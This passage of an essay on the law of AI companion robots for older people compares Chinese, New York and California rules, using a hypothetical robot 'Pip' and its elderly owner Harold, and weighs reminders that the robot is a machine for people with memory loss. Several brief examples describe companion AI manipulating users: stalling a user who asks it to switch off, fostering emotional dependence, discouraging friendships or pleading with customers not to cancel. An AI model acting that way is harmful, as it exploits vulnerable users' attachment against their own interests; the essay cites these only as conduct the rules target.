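China's measures address attachment more directly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists a ban on excessively catering to users, making them emotionally dependent and damaging their real relationships. Providers also may not design a service to replace human contact. They must let people leave easily, including by voice command, and must not prolong the conversation to stop them leaving. If Harold told Pip to switch off and Pip replied, "Wait, I've got one more joke," that would break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule applies if Harold only says he is off to the shops.

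New York and California require companion services to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. New York's procedure must include a referral to a crisis service (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025). Neither state's companion law limits how attached an adult may become. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compared these two laws with a draft of China's measures. In 辛's view, the American approach lets adults decide how close to get to a machine and intervenes mainly in extreme cases, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the design.

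American law on children's use of chatbots is becoming much stricter. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a September 2026 law that will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots. In October, New York banned companion chatbots from flattering anyone under 18 or suggesting to them that the chatbot has emotions. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the ban begins on 1 January. Pip could still tell Harold that it cares about him, but its maker might be breaking the law if Pip said the same to his ten-year-old granddaughter when she visits. A robot in a family home would therefore have to distinguish children from adults.

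### Rules for older users

China is the only one of these jurisdictions whose rules on companion AI include a section on older users. Providers must guide them towards healthy use, warn them prominently about risks and respond promptly when they ask for help. The full text, available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also encourages providers to develop companionship services for older people. Users must register an emergency contact, whom the provider must alert if it finds that the user is facing a major financial loss or is in danger of suicide.

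An earlier draft of the measures prohibited services that simulate older users' relatives, according to Mayer Brown (2026), but the final version bans virtual relatives and partners only for minors. A company in China can therefore sell older people a robot grandchild like Hyodol's if it follows the other rules.

Dropping the complete ban was probably right. Many owners know that the grandchild is pretend and enjoy it, and a ban would have taken it from them to protect people who are confused. But the final text does not replace the ban with a narrower protection for people who are confused. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the measures for using a single criterion to define vulnerable groups, and proposes adding a person's mental condition. This would help a 55-year-old with early-onset dementia, who may be more easily misled than Harold.

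### What no rule covers

Pip can be as funny and as affectionate as its maker likes, within wide limits. No rule discussed here sets a maximum for warmth, and none forbids an adult's robot to say "I missed you". Nor does any specifically cover jokes about a user's memory, which might hurt Harold more than an insincere goodnight. (ElliQ's principle on dignity should prevent them, but it is mainly about privacy.)

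The rules also do little about changes to a robot's personality. China requires notice before a service closes, and a new safety assessment if new technology changes it significantly. However, a company could make Pip less affectionate overnight without telling Harold, as long as the service kept running. Although training language models to be warmer made them less accurate, none of these rules requires a company to test whether its friendly persona gives worse advice than a plain one.

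A legal limit on warmth would be hard to write. In the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Gluck said New York's restrictions for children raise questions about where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". An adult may also reasonably want a robot that calls him "dear". Legislators would probably do better to target harmful uses of warmth, such as discouraging someone from seeing friends, hiding who can read the records or pleading with a customer not to cancel. A company could measure all of these by checking samples of what its robot says.

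### Whether reminders help someone with memory loss

The New York legislator Alex Bores argued for reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people may know they are talking to an AI but gradually start treating it as human, and that a reminder interrupts that process. His argument concerns people who know the fact but have stopped thinking about it. Someone with memory loss may no longer know it, and may forget it again soon after the robot tells them.

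If Harold had memory loss, a daily notice would probably not help him much. More frequent notices would be more likely to come at the right moment, but they would also interrupt conversations he enjoyed, and they could frighten him if he could not work out who was speaking. If he believed that Pip was his grandson, each reminder might feel like losing his grandson.

These dangers are easy to exaggerate. Many people with memory loss might be mildly interested to hear "I'm a robot", or find it funny every time. The arguments for and against reminders are largely speculative, and New York's law sets the same reminder schedule for everyone.

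Reminding people when they seem confused, as ElliQ does, is more promising than reminding them on a fixed timetable, because the explanation comes when it can affect what they do. If Harold saves Pip half his sandwich, Pip can say, "That's kind, but I'm a machine and I don't eat. You have it." Harold only needs to remember this until he finishes his lunch. But the company has not published how often ElliQ detects confusion, and a person may be mistaken without showing it.

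A robot's appearance can also reinforce the fact that it is a robot, as Berlinger and colleagues note of ElliQ. Its lamp-like shape is visible all day, so users don't have to remember being told what it is, whereas a doll that looks like a child constantly gives the wrong impression. For someone with dementia, the choice of body may matter more than the wording of a notice.

Researchers could test this with consenting people with mild cognitive impairment. Each would spend two periods of some weeks, in random order, one with a robot that gives a daily notice and the other with a robot that explains itself only when they seem confused. At unannounced times, an interviewer would ask what the robot is and whether it minds being alone, and a carer would record any distress. If the daily notice made no difference an hour later, legislators would have good reason to let companies replace it with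 explanations when people need them.
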